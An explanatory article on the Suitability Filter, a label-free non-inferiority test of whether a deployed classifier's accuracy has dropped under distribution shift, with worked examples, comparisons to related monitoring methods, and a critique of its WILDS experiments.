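# Stephan Rabanser and the Suitability Filter: testing a deployed classifier without labels

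## Why detecting a change in the data does not show whether accuracy has fallen

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank, for instance, may train one on past loans to separate applicants who will repay from those who will default. It then checks the model's accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on past loans kept out of training. If the bank opens in a region where applicants are younger and have shorter credit histories, the old accuracy figure may not hold there, and the bank cannot simply measure a new one. Defaults take years to show, and applicants the bank turns down never get the chance to repay. A hospital that takes over a diagnostic model from elsewhere has a similar problem if it has too few specialists to check the model's answers.

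The Suitability Filter is a statistical method that compares a classifier's outputs on labeled data from the original setting (the test data) with its outputs on unlabeled data from the new setting (the user data). It returns SUITABLE if the comparison gives strong evidence that accuracy has dropped by no more than a margin chosen beforehand, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise.

The method comes from *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025). Angéline Pouget, the first and corresponding author, was an intern from ETH Zurich and did the work at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The other three authors, Mohammad Yaghini, Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot, were based at those two institutions. *Suitability Filter* was an oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025.

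### Confidence, shift and significance

For each input, a neural network classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The network predicts the class with the largest number, and people commonly read that number as the network's confidence.

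This reading is safe only if the network is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Many networks are overconfident. Engineers can often correct this by dividing all the logits by a constant tuned on labeled data, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that models calibrated in one setting are seldom calibrated in a new one.

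Settings can differ in several ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the relation between an input X and its correct label Y, stays the same. For example, the bank sees more young applicants, but a young applicant with a given file is as likely to repay as before. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. In flu season more patients have flu, but its symptoms are the same as before. A cough is then more likely to mean flu, so label shift generally changes P(Y|X) as well. P(Y|X) can also change in messier ways, as when a recession makes every applicant less likely to repay. Real cases may fit neither covariate shift nor label shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic that changes how common a disease is while mutations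 and vaccines change its symptoms.

All the tests below start from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless the data would be very surprising if it were true. The significance level, often 5%, caps the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Keeping the null hypothesis proves little, because there may not be enough data to reject it even if it is false. The choice of null hypothesis therefore matters a good deal to anyone monitoring a model.

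### Tests for any change

Before his doctorate, Rabanser studied the simplest version of the problem, detecting whether the inputs have changed at all. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested the null hypothesis that old and new inputs come from the same distribution. Statistical tests of this hypothesis lose power on data with as many dimensions as an image, so the researchers first reduced each image to a short list of numbers, then tested whether the lists from the two samples differed. Their reductions included principal component analysis, random projections, autoencoders (networks that learn to compress their input) and the outputs of an ordinary label classifier. They also trained a separate classifier to tell old images from new ones. They imposed ten kinds of shift, from faint noise to the removal of images from one class, on two standard image collections,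 MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and ran the tests with between 10 and 10,000 new images.

The label classifier's softmax outputs worked best overall. For each class, the authors compared the old and new distributions of that class's softmax value with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With K classes, they declared a shift if any test was significant at 5% divided by K. This procedure detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000, while the same tests on raw pixels detected 36% and 72%. It was convenient for practitioners because a deployed classifier already produces these outputs.

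A detected shift may be harmless. In one experiment the authors used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides, and put views from 0 to 175 degrees in the old sample and views from 180 to 355 degrees in the new one. The test correctly found a difference, but the classifier did as well on the new views as on the old. Their procedure also found a shift between the official training and test images of MNIST, which researchers had assumed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is very strong evidence of a difference, but the difference does not noticeably reduce accuracy.

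Whether a test detects a change also depends on the sample size. The mildest combination of rotation, translation and zoom went undetected in every run with 20 images, but with 10,000 images the softmax tests detected the same change 93% of the time. A busy service that tests for any difference will eventually find one, and the p-value does not measure how much accuracy the classifier has lost.

Rabanser and colleagues looked for a way to separate harmful shifts from benign ones. They took the images that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently assigned to the new sample, obtained true labels for them, and checked the label classifier's accuracy on them. This worked with roughly 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images in the sample. But it still needs some labels, which they call a strong assumption.

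### Tests for harmful change

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly for a harmful increase in error. The user picks a measure of error and a tolerance, and the null hypothesis is that the error in the new setting exceeds the old error by no more than the tolerance. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the old error from labeled data. As labels arrive from the new setting, it updates a lower confidence bound on the new error, and it raises an alarm once the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. For example, if the upper bound on the old error is 12% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the method raises an alarm once the lower bound on the new error exceeds 17%. The bounds stay valid however often the user checks them, so continuous monitoring does not inflate the false alarm rate.

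The method poses two difficulties for the bank. First, it needs true labels for at least some new cases, and these may arrive late, which delays the alarm. Second, its null hypothesis is that the model is fine, so the absence of an alarm after 50 labels is very little evidence that the model is fine. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also takes "no harmful shift" as the null hypothesis, caps the probability of a false alarm, and then aims to shorten the time to a correct one. The Suitability Filter instead uses a non-inferiority test, whose null hypothesis is that performance has dropped unacceptably, and declares performance acceptable only if the data provide clear evidence against that. Scarce data therefore tend to lead to INCONCLUSIVE, which seems the right default for someone deciding whether to deploy.

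Pouget and colleagues dismiss earlier detectors of harmful shift because they rely on true labels or on ensembles of models. The objection about labels applies to Podkopaev and Ramdas but not to the other work they cite. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses no labels from the new setting. Its method, the Detectron, trains additional classifiers to fit the original labeled training data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on as many new inputs as possible. It weights the disagreements so that all of them together count for less than one training example. A classifier that fits the training data therefore has little room to disagree on new inputs that resemble that data, but can easily disagree on inputs in a region where the training data do not constrain its predictions.

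Ginsberg and colleagues turn this into a test by repeating the procedure on 100 random samples of unseen data from the original setting. The test raises an alarm if the disagreement on the new inputs exceeds the 95th percentile of those runs. They tried it on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, where the shift is a change of hospital. With ten images, the test detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best older method.

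The main obstacles to using the Detectron are that it needs the original training data at deployment and a newly trained ensemble for every check. It also has no margin for an acceptable drop in accuracy. An alarm is a sign that the classifier is receiving inputs its training does not support, but the bank would still not know whether accuracy had fallen by one point or by fifteen.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a label-free monitor from the same year as the Suitability Filter that removes the first two obstacles. The method gives the classifier a Bayesian last layer, which produces a probability distribution over logits instead of one fixed set. D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions from that distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the classifier's own predictions.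 It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates for samples from the original setting. Once the classifier is in use, D3M needs neither the training data nor further training.

In the hospital experiments, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly declined on later patients, and their monitor, D3M, rarely raised an alarm. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in other age groups, performance fell clearly and D3M raised the alarm. A good monitor should behave this way, whereas a test for any change can raise an alarm even when performance holds up. D3M was less reliable on small samples. With 20 patients from a heart disease dataset, it detected the deterioration 25% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points across ten runs,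 while the Detectron reached 57%.

Other methods can therefore also detect deterioration without labels. The Suitability Filter differs from D3M and the Detectron in that it uses an explicit margin, stated in points of accuracy, and reverses the burden of proof.

### Estimates of accuracy without labels

A margin in points of accuracy requires some estimate of accuracy on the user data, and a separate literature covers how to get one. Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method called Average Thresholded Confidence. It uses labeled data from the original setting to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of inputs below the threshold equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is 90% accurate on that data, 10% of the inputs fall below the threshold. If 18% of the new inputs fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on them is 82%. Garg and colleagues tested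 the method on image and text data with both artificial and natural shifts, and its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

The output is a single number, such as 82%, with no indication of whether the new sample held 50 inputs or 50,000. The method also has no rule for deciding whether 82% is acceptably close to 90%. Pouget and colleagues say their work differs from all the literature on accuracy estimation in this respect, because they want a yes-or-no decision about accuracy relative to labeled test data, based on a statistical test.

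Garg and colleagues also proved a result that limits every method in this area, including the filter. Even someone who knows the original distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if further assumptions about the shift determine the new probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X).

Their example has two classes, each producing inputs along its own bell curve. In the new setting, the inputs are a different mixture of the same two curves. This could be label shift, where one class has become more common, or covariate shift, where inputs in one region have become more common and each input keeps its old label probabilities. Both explanations fit the unlabeled data exactly, so collecting more of it cannot show which is right, but they imply different error rates for the same classifier. Under covariate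 shift, the accuracy is determined as long as the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones. Pouget and colleagues designed the filter for covariate shift.

### Comparing two samples by a test

The idea of deciding by a test came from research on stolen models by Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), two of whom later co-wrote the filter paper. Their paper, *Dataset Inference*, is about an owner who suspects that a competitor has copied their model. A copy retains traces of the original's training data, and its predictions tend to be slightly more certain on those data than on comparable data from elsewhere.

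The trace is of almost no use on any one input. Maini and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified linear model with 50,000 training examples, someone judging a single example would guess correctly about 53% of the time whether it had been in the training set. Pooling the signal over the whole set makes the right answer practically certain. In experiments on real image classifiers, owners could establish theft with more than 99% confidence by revealing only 50 of their training examples. The procedure trains a small model to turn measurements of certainty into a score for each input, then uses a hypothesis test to compare the two samples' scores. The result is either a finding of theft or "inconclusive", never a finding of innocence.

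The Suitability Filter is built like dataset inference, with weak signals for each input, a small model that combines them, a test on two samples and a one-sided verdict. Pouget and colleagues point to two changes. They essentially swap the null and alternative hypotheses, and they train the small model only on labeled data from the original setting, whereas dataset inference can use representative data from both sides. The second change is the risky one, because the small model learns what a correct answer looks like in one setting and then has to recognize correct answers in another.

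### Judging single inputs and judging a dataset

Most of Rabanser's doctoral work was on a different approach to reliability, selective prediction, which lets a model decline to answer individual inputs on which it is likely to be wrong. A scoring function rates the model's uncertainty about each input, and the model answers only if the score is below a threshold. The bank could, for example, send the tenth of its applications with the highest uncertainty scores to a loan officer.

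In his University of Toronto thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) argues that the training process already provides the information needed to identify likely errors. If saved versions of a network from different stages of training disagree about an input, the finished network is more likely to get it wrong. Measuring this disagreement requires no change to the network or its training, and is compatible with differential privacy, a formal protection for the people in the training data. The thesis also describes how an operator could abuse the technique by making a model artificially unsure about certain groups in order to refuse them service, and presents a cryptographic audit to guard against this. Rabanser lists the Suitability Filter among his research outside the thesis, and names model suitability under distribution shift as a direction for future work.

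Selective prediction and the suitability filter use similar signals. Selective prediction depends on ranking individual predictions correctly, with wrong answers scored as more doubtful than correct ones. Rabanser shows that the usual calibration methods cannot repair a bad ranking, because they rescale the scores without changing their order. The filter judges a whole dataset at once, so it depends instead on the average score being right.

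If the classifier gets 80 of 100 loan applications right, a model that gives every application an 80% chance of being right has the correct average, but it is useless for choosing which ones to send to the loan officer. Its average would also stay at 80% in the new region, however accurate the classifier was there. A model that gives 45% to each of the 80 correct answers and 5% to each of the 20 wrong ones ranks them perfectly, but its average of 37% badly underestimates accuracy. The filter needs signals that fall by the right amount when the classifier starts to make more mistakes.

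## How the filter turns model outputs into a verdict

To check its classifier in the new region, the bank has to give the filter six inputs:

- the classifier, M, with its logits for every application
- the test data, D_test, which are labeled past loans
- a second set of labeled past loans, D_sf, for fitting the correctness estimator, a small model that turns the signals for one input into a probability that the classifier is right about it
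- the user data, D_u, which are the unlabeled applications from the new region
- the margin, m
- the significance level, α, set here at 5%

The two labeled sets should not overlap with each other or with the classifier's training data. Classifiers tend to be unusually accurate and confident on their own training data, so an estimator fitted there would overestimate how often confident predictions are correct on other data. If the bank fitted the estimator on the test data, it would fit those loans better than any others, which would bias the comparison with the new applications.

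### The definition of suitability

Pouget and colleagues call a classifier suitable for the user data if

Acc(M, D_u) ≥ Acc(M, D_test) − m,

where Acc is the share of inputs the classifier gets right. With a test accuracy of 80% and a margin of 3 percentage points (m = 0.03), the bank's classifier is suitable if it is right about at least 77% of the new applications. The definition is relative, so a classifier that gets only 55% of the test data right would still be suitable at 52%. It also treats all mistakes alike, although a loan that defaults may cost the bank far more than a good customer turned away.

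The bank has to choose the margin itself. Non-inferiority tests are common in clinical trials, where researchers use them to show, for example, that a cheaper treatment works nearly as well as the standard one. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes a widespread guideline that the margin should be at most half of a cautious estimate of the standard treatment's benefit over a placebo. Otherwise a treatment could pass the test and be hardly better than a placebo. The bank could reason in the same way. If 70% of past applicants repaid, a rule that predicts repayment for everyone is 70% accurate, and the classifier's advantage over that rule is 10 points. Half of that is 5 points, so a margin of 3 would be acceptable and a margin of 10 would be far too large.

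The filter cannot check the inequality without labels, so it replaces both accuracies with estimates and tests the difference between them.

### Twelve signals from one set of logits

The filter first computes suitability signals, numbers that help predict whether the classifier is right about a given input. Pouget and colleagues use twelve, all computed from the logits z₁, …, z_K for the K classes or from the softmax values p₁, …, p_K. The table shows four of them for two inputs to a three-class classifier. The first input has logits 4, 2 and 1, and the second has 2, 1.5 and 1.

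| Signal | Formula | Logits 4, 2, 1 | Logits 2, 1.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum confidence | largest p | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k ln p_k | 0.52 | 1.02 |
| Top-two logit difference | largest z − second-largest z | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(z_k) | −4.17 | −2.68 |

Entropy measures how evenly the softmax values are spread over the classes. It is 0 if one class has all the probability, and it is ln K (here 1.10) if all classes are equally likely. The classifier is less certain about the second input by all four measures.

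Energy contains information that the softmax values don't. If all three logits of the first input rose by 10, the softmax values, the entropy and the top-two difference would stay the same, but the energy would fall from −4.17 to −14.17. This is useful if a network tends to produce smaller logits overall for unfamiliar inputs, because its energy may then look unusual even though its confidence looks normal.

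Three of the other eight signals are the standard deviation of the softmax values, the ratio of the two largest and the sum of the largest few. Another three are the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the logits. The seventh is the loss, −ln of the maximum confidence, which is the usual training penalty computed as if the predicted class were correct. The eighth is the margin loss, which is the loss for the predicted class minus the loss for the runner-up.

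The twelve signals are partly redundant. The margin loss is the top-two logit difference with its sign reversed. The energy equals minus the maximum logit minus the loss, so any two of these three determine the third. Other signals are nonlinear functions of each other. For example, the ratio of the two largest softmax values is e raised to the power of the top-two logit difference. For a classifier with two classes, like the bank's, all twelve signals are functions of two logits. Still, a simple estimator can benefit from having the same information on several scales, and Pouget and colleagues report that combining signals generally gave robust results.

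### From signals to a probability of being right

The second step is to fit the correctness estimator on D_sf. The classifier makes a prediction for each loan in this set, and since the bank knows how the loan turned out, it can record a 1 if the prediction was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The estimator then learns to predict these ones and zeros from the signals. Pouget and colleagues use logistic regression, which multiplies each signal s_j by a weight w_j, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

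p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁s₁ + … + w₁₂s₁₂))).

Suppose b is −0.5, the weight on the top-two logit difference is 1, and all other weights are 0. The first input in the table then gets a probability of 0.82 and the second gets 0.50.

This estimator judges whether a case is of a kind the classifier usually gets right. It doesn't predict the label itself, such as whether an applicant will repay. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* that estimating error can be easier than predicting the label. If a model is good overall but poor on certain subgroups, an error estimator only has to recognize those subgroups.

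Pouget and colleagues also tried more flexible models as the estimator, but these did not improve on logistic regression. This is not very surprising, because the signals already summarize confidence and most rise or fall fairly steadily with the chance of a correct answer, so there is little complicated structure for a flexible model to learn. Flexible models can also more easily memorize the fitting data. For example, a decision tree that keeps splitting until every group contains only right or only wrong predictions will give probabilities of 0 and 1, which are usually far too extreme for new inputs.

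Another advantage of logistic regression is that its average predicted probability on the fitting data equals the actual share of correct predictions, provided it is fitted by maximum likelihood with an unpenalized intercept. If the classifier classifies 80% of the loans in D_sf correctly, the estimator's probabilities for those loans average 80%. This property matters most for the filter because the filter relies on averages, but it is guaranteed only on the fitting data.

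### Estimated accuracy

In the third step, the bank applies the fitted estimator to every input in the test data and the user data. It then averages the probabilities within each dataset to estimate the classifier's accuracy on that dataset.

The filter averages the probabilities rather than counting how many are above one half. If 100 applications each have an 80% chance of a correct prediction, the expected number of correct predictions is 80. The average matches this, whereas counting the applications above one half would give 100.

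The bank estimates the classifier's accuracy on the test data, even though it already knows the true figure, so that errors shared by both estimates cancel. If the estimator's average is 2 points too high on both datasets, the difference between the two averages is still correct. If the bank instead compared the estimate for the user data with the true test accuracy, a real drop would look 2 points smaller than it is. The cancellation fails if the estimator's error differs between the two datasets, and Pouget and colleagues propose a corrected margin for that case.

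### The non-inferiority test

The two averages come from limited samples, so the difference between them is partly luck. The fourth step is a test of what the averages would be with unlimited data from each setting. Write μ_test and μ_u for those long-run averages. The hypotheses are

H₀: μ_u < μ_test − m (the classifier is not good enough)

H₁: μ_u ≥ μ_test − m (the classifier is good enough).

The filter returns SUITABLE if the p-value is at most α, and INCONCLUSIVE otherwise.

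If the hypotheses were reversed, the classifier could pass because there was too little data. Suppose the bank had only 20 new applications, and the classifier's estimated accuracy was 72% on them, against 80% on the test data. The apparent drop of 8 points would be well beyond the margin of 3, but it would not be statistically significant with so few applications, so the classifier would pass.

Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference. Only 23% of the studies used a suitable test with a margin fixed in advance.

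The filter's test uses Welch's t statistic:

t = (x̄_u + m − x̄_test) / √(s²_test/n_test + s²_u/n_u).

In this formula, x̄ is a dataset's estimated accuracy, s is the standard deviation of its individual probabilities and n is its size. The numerator is the distance between the user average and the lowest acceptable value. The denominator is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between the averages typically varies from one pair of samples to the next. Welch's version of the t-test lets the two datasets have different standard deviations, which is sensible because a shift can easily make the estimator's probabilities more spread out.

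### A worked example

Suppose the bank has 2,000 test loans, and the estimator's probabilities for them have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20. For 1,000 new applications, the mean is 0.785 and the standard deviation is 0.22. Estimated accuracy has dropped by 1.5 points, and the margin is 3 points.

The numerator is 0.785 + 0.03 − 0.80 = 0.015. The standard error is √(0.20²/2000 + 0.22²/1000), or about 0.00827. Dividing the numerator by the standard error gives t ≈ 1.81 and a p-value of about 0.035. If the long-run drop were exactly 3 points, samples at least this favorable would turn up about 3.5% of the time. The p-value is below 5%, so the verdict is SUITABLE.

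A confidence bound gives the same verdict and may be easier to interpret. With 95% confidence, estimated accuracy has dropped by at most about 2.9 points, which is just inside the margin.

If the bank has only 400 new applications, with the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error rises to 0.0119, t falls to about 1.26 and p rises to about 0.10. The 95% bound on the drop is about 3.5 points, so the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE. With these averages and standard deviations, the bank needs about 770 applications to get a SUITABLE verdict.

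If the long-run drop in estimated accuracy is 1.5 points, the bank would get SUITABLE from only about 57% of samples, even with 1,000 applications in each, and INCONCLUSIVE from the rest.

With a margin of zero and 1,000 applications, the estimated accuracy on the user data would have to be at least about 81.4%, which is higher than on the test data, to earn a SUITABLE verdict. A classifier whose estimated accuracy had not changed would get INCONCLUSIVE 95% of the time.

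Oddly, the filter reaches a firmer conclusion in this example without labels than an ordinary test would reach with them. Suppose the bank had labels for all 3,000 cases, and the classifier's true accuracies in the two samples were 80% and 78.5%. Each case would then count as 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, and these values vary much more than the estimator's probabilities do. The standard error would be about 0.0158, t about 0.95 and the verdict INCONCLUSIVE. The filter's firmer conclusion is legitimate if the estimator's probabilities are right, but the p-value accounts only for chance in which inputs were sampled, not for errors in the estimator.

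### The direction of the p-value

Anyone who writes their own version of the filter could get the p-value wrong. In their appendix, Pouget and colleagues define t with the opposite sign, as the test average minus the sum of the user average and the margin, so negative values favor suitability. They then halve a two-sided p-value to get the one-sided one. According to UCLA's *What are the differences between one-tailed and two-tailed tests*, halving is correct if the difference points in the direction of the alternative hypothesis. Otherwise, the correct p-value is 1 minus half the two-sided value.

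Suppose the estimated accuracy on the bank's 1,000 new applications were 70%, a drop of 10 points. With the sign convention of the worked example, t would be about −8.5 and the two-sided p-value would be practically zero. A program that always halved this p-value, whatever the sign of t, would declare the classifier SUITABLE, even though the correct one-sided p-value is practically 1.

In the description of their public code, Pouget and colleagues specify a one-sided test with the correct hypotheses but don't say how the program computes the p-value. Their results suggest that it doesn't simply halve a two-sided p-value regardless of the direction of the difference. That would have passed the worst cases, but they report that the filter caught every accuracy drop of more than 3% on a collection of satellite images.

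The standard t-test function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, runs a two-sided test and assumes equal variances by default. To avoid halving, the bank can add m to each of the user probabilities, switch off the assumption of equal variances and choose the one-sided test of whether the user mean is greater. Leaving the variance setting unchanged would do less damage than testing in the wrong direction. In the worked example, it would raise t from 1.81 to 1.87.

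### What the two verdicts mean

The filter can return SUITABLE even when accuracy has fallen. If the bank had 20,000 cases in each dataset and the same averages as before, the drop of 1.5 points would be about seven standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming evidence that estimated accuracy fell. The drop would also be about seven standard errors below the 3-point margin, so the verdict would be SUITABLE. Axelsson notes that, similarly, a new treatment in a clinical trial can be significantly worse than the standard one and still be non-inferior.

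INCONCLUSIVE is harder to interpret because it covers very different situations. The table below uses the same test data and 3-point margin as the worked example. The last column gives the p-value for the reverse test, whose null hypothesis is that the classifier is still good enough.

| User inputs | Estimated accuracy | t | p | Verdict | p, reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.5% | 1.81 | 0.035 | SUITABLE | 0.965 |
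| 400 | 78.5% | 1.26 | 0.10 | INCONCLUSIVE | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 74% | −3.63 | > 0.999 | INCONCLUSIVE | < 0.001 |

The filter returns INCONCLUSIVE both when the bank has too little data (400 applications, with an estimated accuracy of 78.5%) and when it has strong evidence of an unacceptable drop in accuracy (1,000 applications, with an estimated accuracy of 74%). The bank therefore cannot treat INCONCLUSIVE as an alarm.

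The filter can certify that performance has not dropped by much, but showing a large drop requires the reverse test. Pouget and colleagues blur this distinction when they describe the filter as a way to detect performance deterioration. Rabanser writes in his thesis that an ideal suitability filter would give practitioners "interpretable warnings when a model is likely to fail", but an INCONCLUSIVE verdict alone is not such a warning.

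With almost no extra work, the bank could also test whether estimated accuracy has fallen by more than the margin. The authors' program reports the p-value along with the verdict, and for the same data and margin, the p-value of this reverse test is 1 minus that number. A reported p-value above 0.95 is therefore significant evidence of such a fall at the 5% level, while a p-value of 0.10 means that the bank needs more data. Three outcomes would be more useful to the bank than two: certify the classifier, raise an alarm or keep collecting data.

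Amoukou and colleagues built a full monitoring system around the reverse test. They extended the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which needs labels from the new setting, by training a second model to estimate the first model's errors. The Suitability Filter averages probabilities of correctness, but Amoukou and colleagues decided against averaging their estimated errors because, without labels, it is difficult to know whether the averages are still reliable after a shift. Instead, they use labeled data from the original setting to choose the threshold that best separates large errors from small ones. The system then tracks the proportion of new inputs whose estimated error is above the threshold, and raises an alarm when this proportion is too high even after allowing for a tolerance and sampling error.

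Their estimator therefore only has to put most inputs in the right order. In experiments on four datasets, including house prices and credit applications, the estimators predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of the variation. Yet even after the shift, usually no more than a quarter of the inputs they flagged were false discoveries, though the share sometimes reached 40%. The guarantee against false alarms still depends on the assumption that inputs with small errors but high estimated errors do not become more common in the new data. Amoukou and colleagues found that realistic shifts violated this assumption only slightly.

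Their alarm also stays valid when someone checks it continuously, while the filter's test assumes a single look at a sample whose size does not depend on the results. If the bank responds to an INCONCLUSIVE verdict by waiting for more applications and rerunning the filter until it gets SUITABLE, the chance of wrongly passing an unsuitable classifier rises above 5%. The bank can avoid this by planning the number of looks in advance and dividing α among them. With two planned looks, each test would use a significance level of 2.5%, and the bank's p-value of 0.035 from 1,000 applications would no longer be enough for a SUITABLE verdict.

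## What the experiments found

To check the filter's verdicts against the true accuracy on user data, Pouget and colleagues ran it on labeled benchmark datasets and hid the user labels from it. The three datasets come from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts arose naturally. *Wilds* (2020), the paper that introduced the collection, lists different hospitals, cameras, countries and time periods among the causes.

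### Three datasets

FMoW consists of satellite images, which the classifier sorted into 62 kinds of building or land use. The classifier was a DenseNet-121, an image network with 121 layers. The shifted images were from later years than the training images.

RxRx1 consists of microscope images of cells. The classifier, a 50-layer network called ResNet-50, has to identify the genetic treatment the cells received. The shifted images come from new experimental batches. Small differences in laboratory conditions make each batch look slightly different, and according to the WILDS website, the goal is to isolate the biological signal from these batch effects.

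DistilBERT, a small language model, classifies the online comments in CivilComments as toxic or not. The training data include comments about all the social groups studied, so the shift is in how often each group comes up.

The researchers divided the data into subsets, or folds, and used each fold as user data. They formed the folds by year and region for FMoW, by cell type for RxRx1, and by the group mentioned for CivilComments. Some user folds came from the same years or batches as the training data, and others were shifted.

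The classifier's true accuracy varies widely between folds. On FMoW, it gets 68% of the images right in the best fold, Europe in 2014, and 33.5% in the worst, which is from Africa. A shift in the data does not always lower accuracy, since the Europe fold is shifted and the best fold without a shift reaches only about 66%.

### Results with a margin of zero

The main experiments used a margin of zero and a significance level of 5%. With a margin of zero, the correct verdict is SUITABLE if the classifier is at least as accurate on the user data as on the test data, and INCONCLUSIVE if it is even slightly less accurate. The results for FMoW were as follows.

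| User data | Correct verdicts | False positive rate | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 81.8% | 0.027 | 0.969 |
| Shifted | 91.9% | 0.018 | 0.965 |

The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable cases that the filter passed. The ROC area measures how well the p-values separate suitable cases from unsuitable ones, whatever significance level the user picks. It is the probability that a randomly chosen suitable case has a lower p-value than a randomly chosen unsuitable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

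The filter was right more often on shifted data than on familiar data, even though shifted data should be harder, because a larger share of the shifted folds are unsuitable. INCONCLUSIVE, the filter's default, is the right verdict for those folds. Suppose half the familiar folds and a fifth of the shifted ones were suitable, and the filter recognized 66% of the suitable folds in both groups. With the false positive rates in the table, it would be right about 82% of the time on familiar data and 92% on shifted data, which is what the researchers found. A program that always returned INCONCLUSIVE would be right 50% of the time on familiar data and 80% on shifted data. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on the mix of suitable and unsuitable folds, and it is almost the same for both groups.

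Most of the mistakes must therefore be suitable cases that the filter failed to pass. Such mistakes are likely with a margin of zero, because a classifier whose accuracy has risen by half a point counts as suitable but is very hard to tell apart from one whose accuracy has fallen by half a point.

The false positive rates are below the 5% significance level, but this supports the guarantee less than it seems to. The 5% cap matters most when accuracy has dropped by slightly more than the margin allows, because large drops should almost never pass. An average over drops of all sizes can be 2.7% even if the rate near the margin is well above 5%.

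### Drops of more than three points

Pouget and colleagues also sorted the FMoW cases by the true difference in accuracy. The filter's errors were concentrated where this difference was near zero. In about 8,400 cases, accuracy on the user data was more than 3 points lower than on the test data, and the filter passed none of them. Pouget and colleagues base their statement that the filter detects every drop of more than 3 points on this result.

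The result is for a margin of zero, so the filter is right about a drop of 3 points whenever it doesn't find a significant improvement. An estimator that didn't respond to the data would also be right about 95% of the time. The high ROC area shows that the filter does much better than such an estimator overall, but the 3-point result is little evidence of how the filter would perform if a user set the margin at 3 points.

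The number of cases also needs some unpacking. The researchers describe the FMoW results as covering 29,000 experiments. There were 16 familiar and 30 shifted user folds. For each of these, they split the remaining familiar data into 15 parts, used one part as the test data and another to fit the correctness estimator, and went through every combination. They repeated everything with three separately trained networks. The total is

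(16 + 30) × 15 × 14 × 3 = 28,980.

These trials are far from independent. Each user fold appears 630 times, and only the comparison data and the network change. Folds can also share images, since every image has both a year and a region. The three networks have the same architecture and training data. If the classifier happens to be uncertain to the right degree about African images, the filter will get hundreds of cases right for the same reason.

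If the 8,400 trials were independent, seeing no failures would give 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.04%. But 8,400 cases could come from as few as 14 user folds, and 14 independent successes would only show that the failure rate is below about 19%. Even if all 46 folds contributed and were independent, the bound would be about 6%. The evidence for how the filter will do on a new region therefore amounts to dozens of trials, all on one collection of satellite images.

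### Single signals

The researchers also ran the filter with one signal at a time. Energy alone did about as well as all twelve signals together. With only the standard deviation of the logits, the filter had a false positive rate of 0.812 on shifted data.

This is much worse than using a signal unrelated to accuracy, which would wrongly pass only about 5% of unsuitable cases. For 81% to pass, the estimated accuracy must have risen significantly in most of the cases where true accuracy fell. The estimator had learned from familiar data how the spread of the logits relates to correct answers, and applying this relation to the new images moved its estimates in the wrong direction.

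The full filter includes this signal and still had a false positive rate of only 0.018, so the other signals evidently offset its errors, which is a good reason to combine them. Choosing energy alone based on these results would be risky, because the researchers needed labels from the shifted data to find out which signals worked there. A bank opening in a new region has no such labels, and the signal that fails on loan applications might be a different one.

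### Why a margin above zero is harder

The filter's accuracy estimates were not as good as its verdicts. Pouget and colleagues found that the filter often overestimated accuracy on shifted data, and by a larger margin as true accuracy fell, so it underestimated large drops in accuracy.

This can happen when images with the same signals are harder to classify in a new region. Suppose that half the familiar images are "clear", with signals that go with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are "doubtful", with a 50% chance. Accuracy is 70%. In the new region, only 35% of the images look clear, so the estimator puts accuracy at 64%. But the classifier gets only 86% of the clear images and 46% of the doubtful ones right there, so true accuracy is 60%. The estimate accounts for the larger share of doubtful images but not for the lower accuracy within each group, so it captures only 6 points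 of the 10-point drop.

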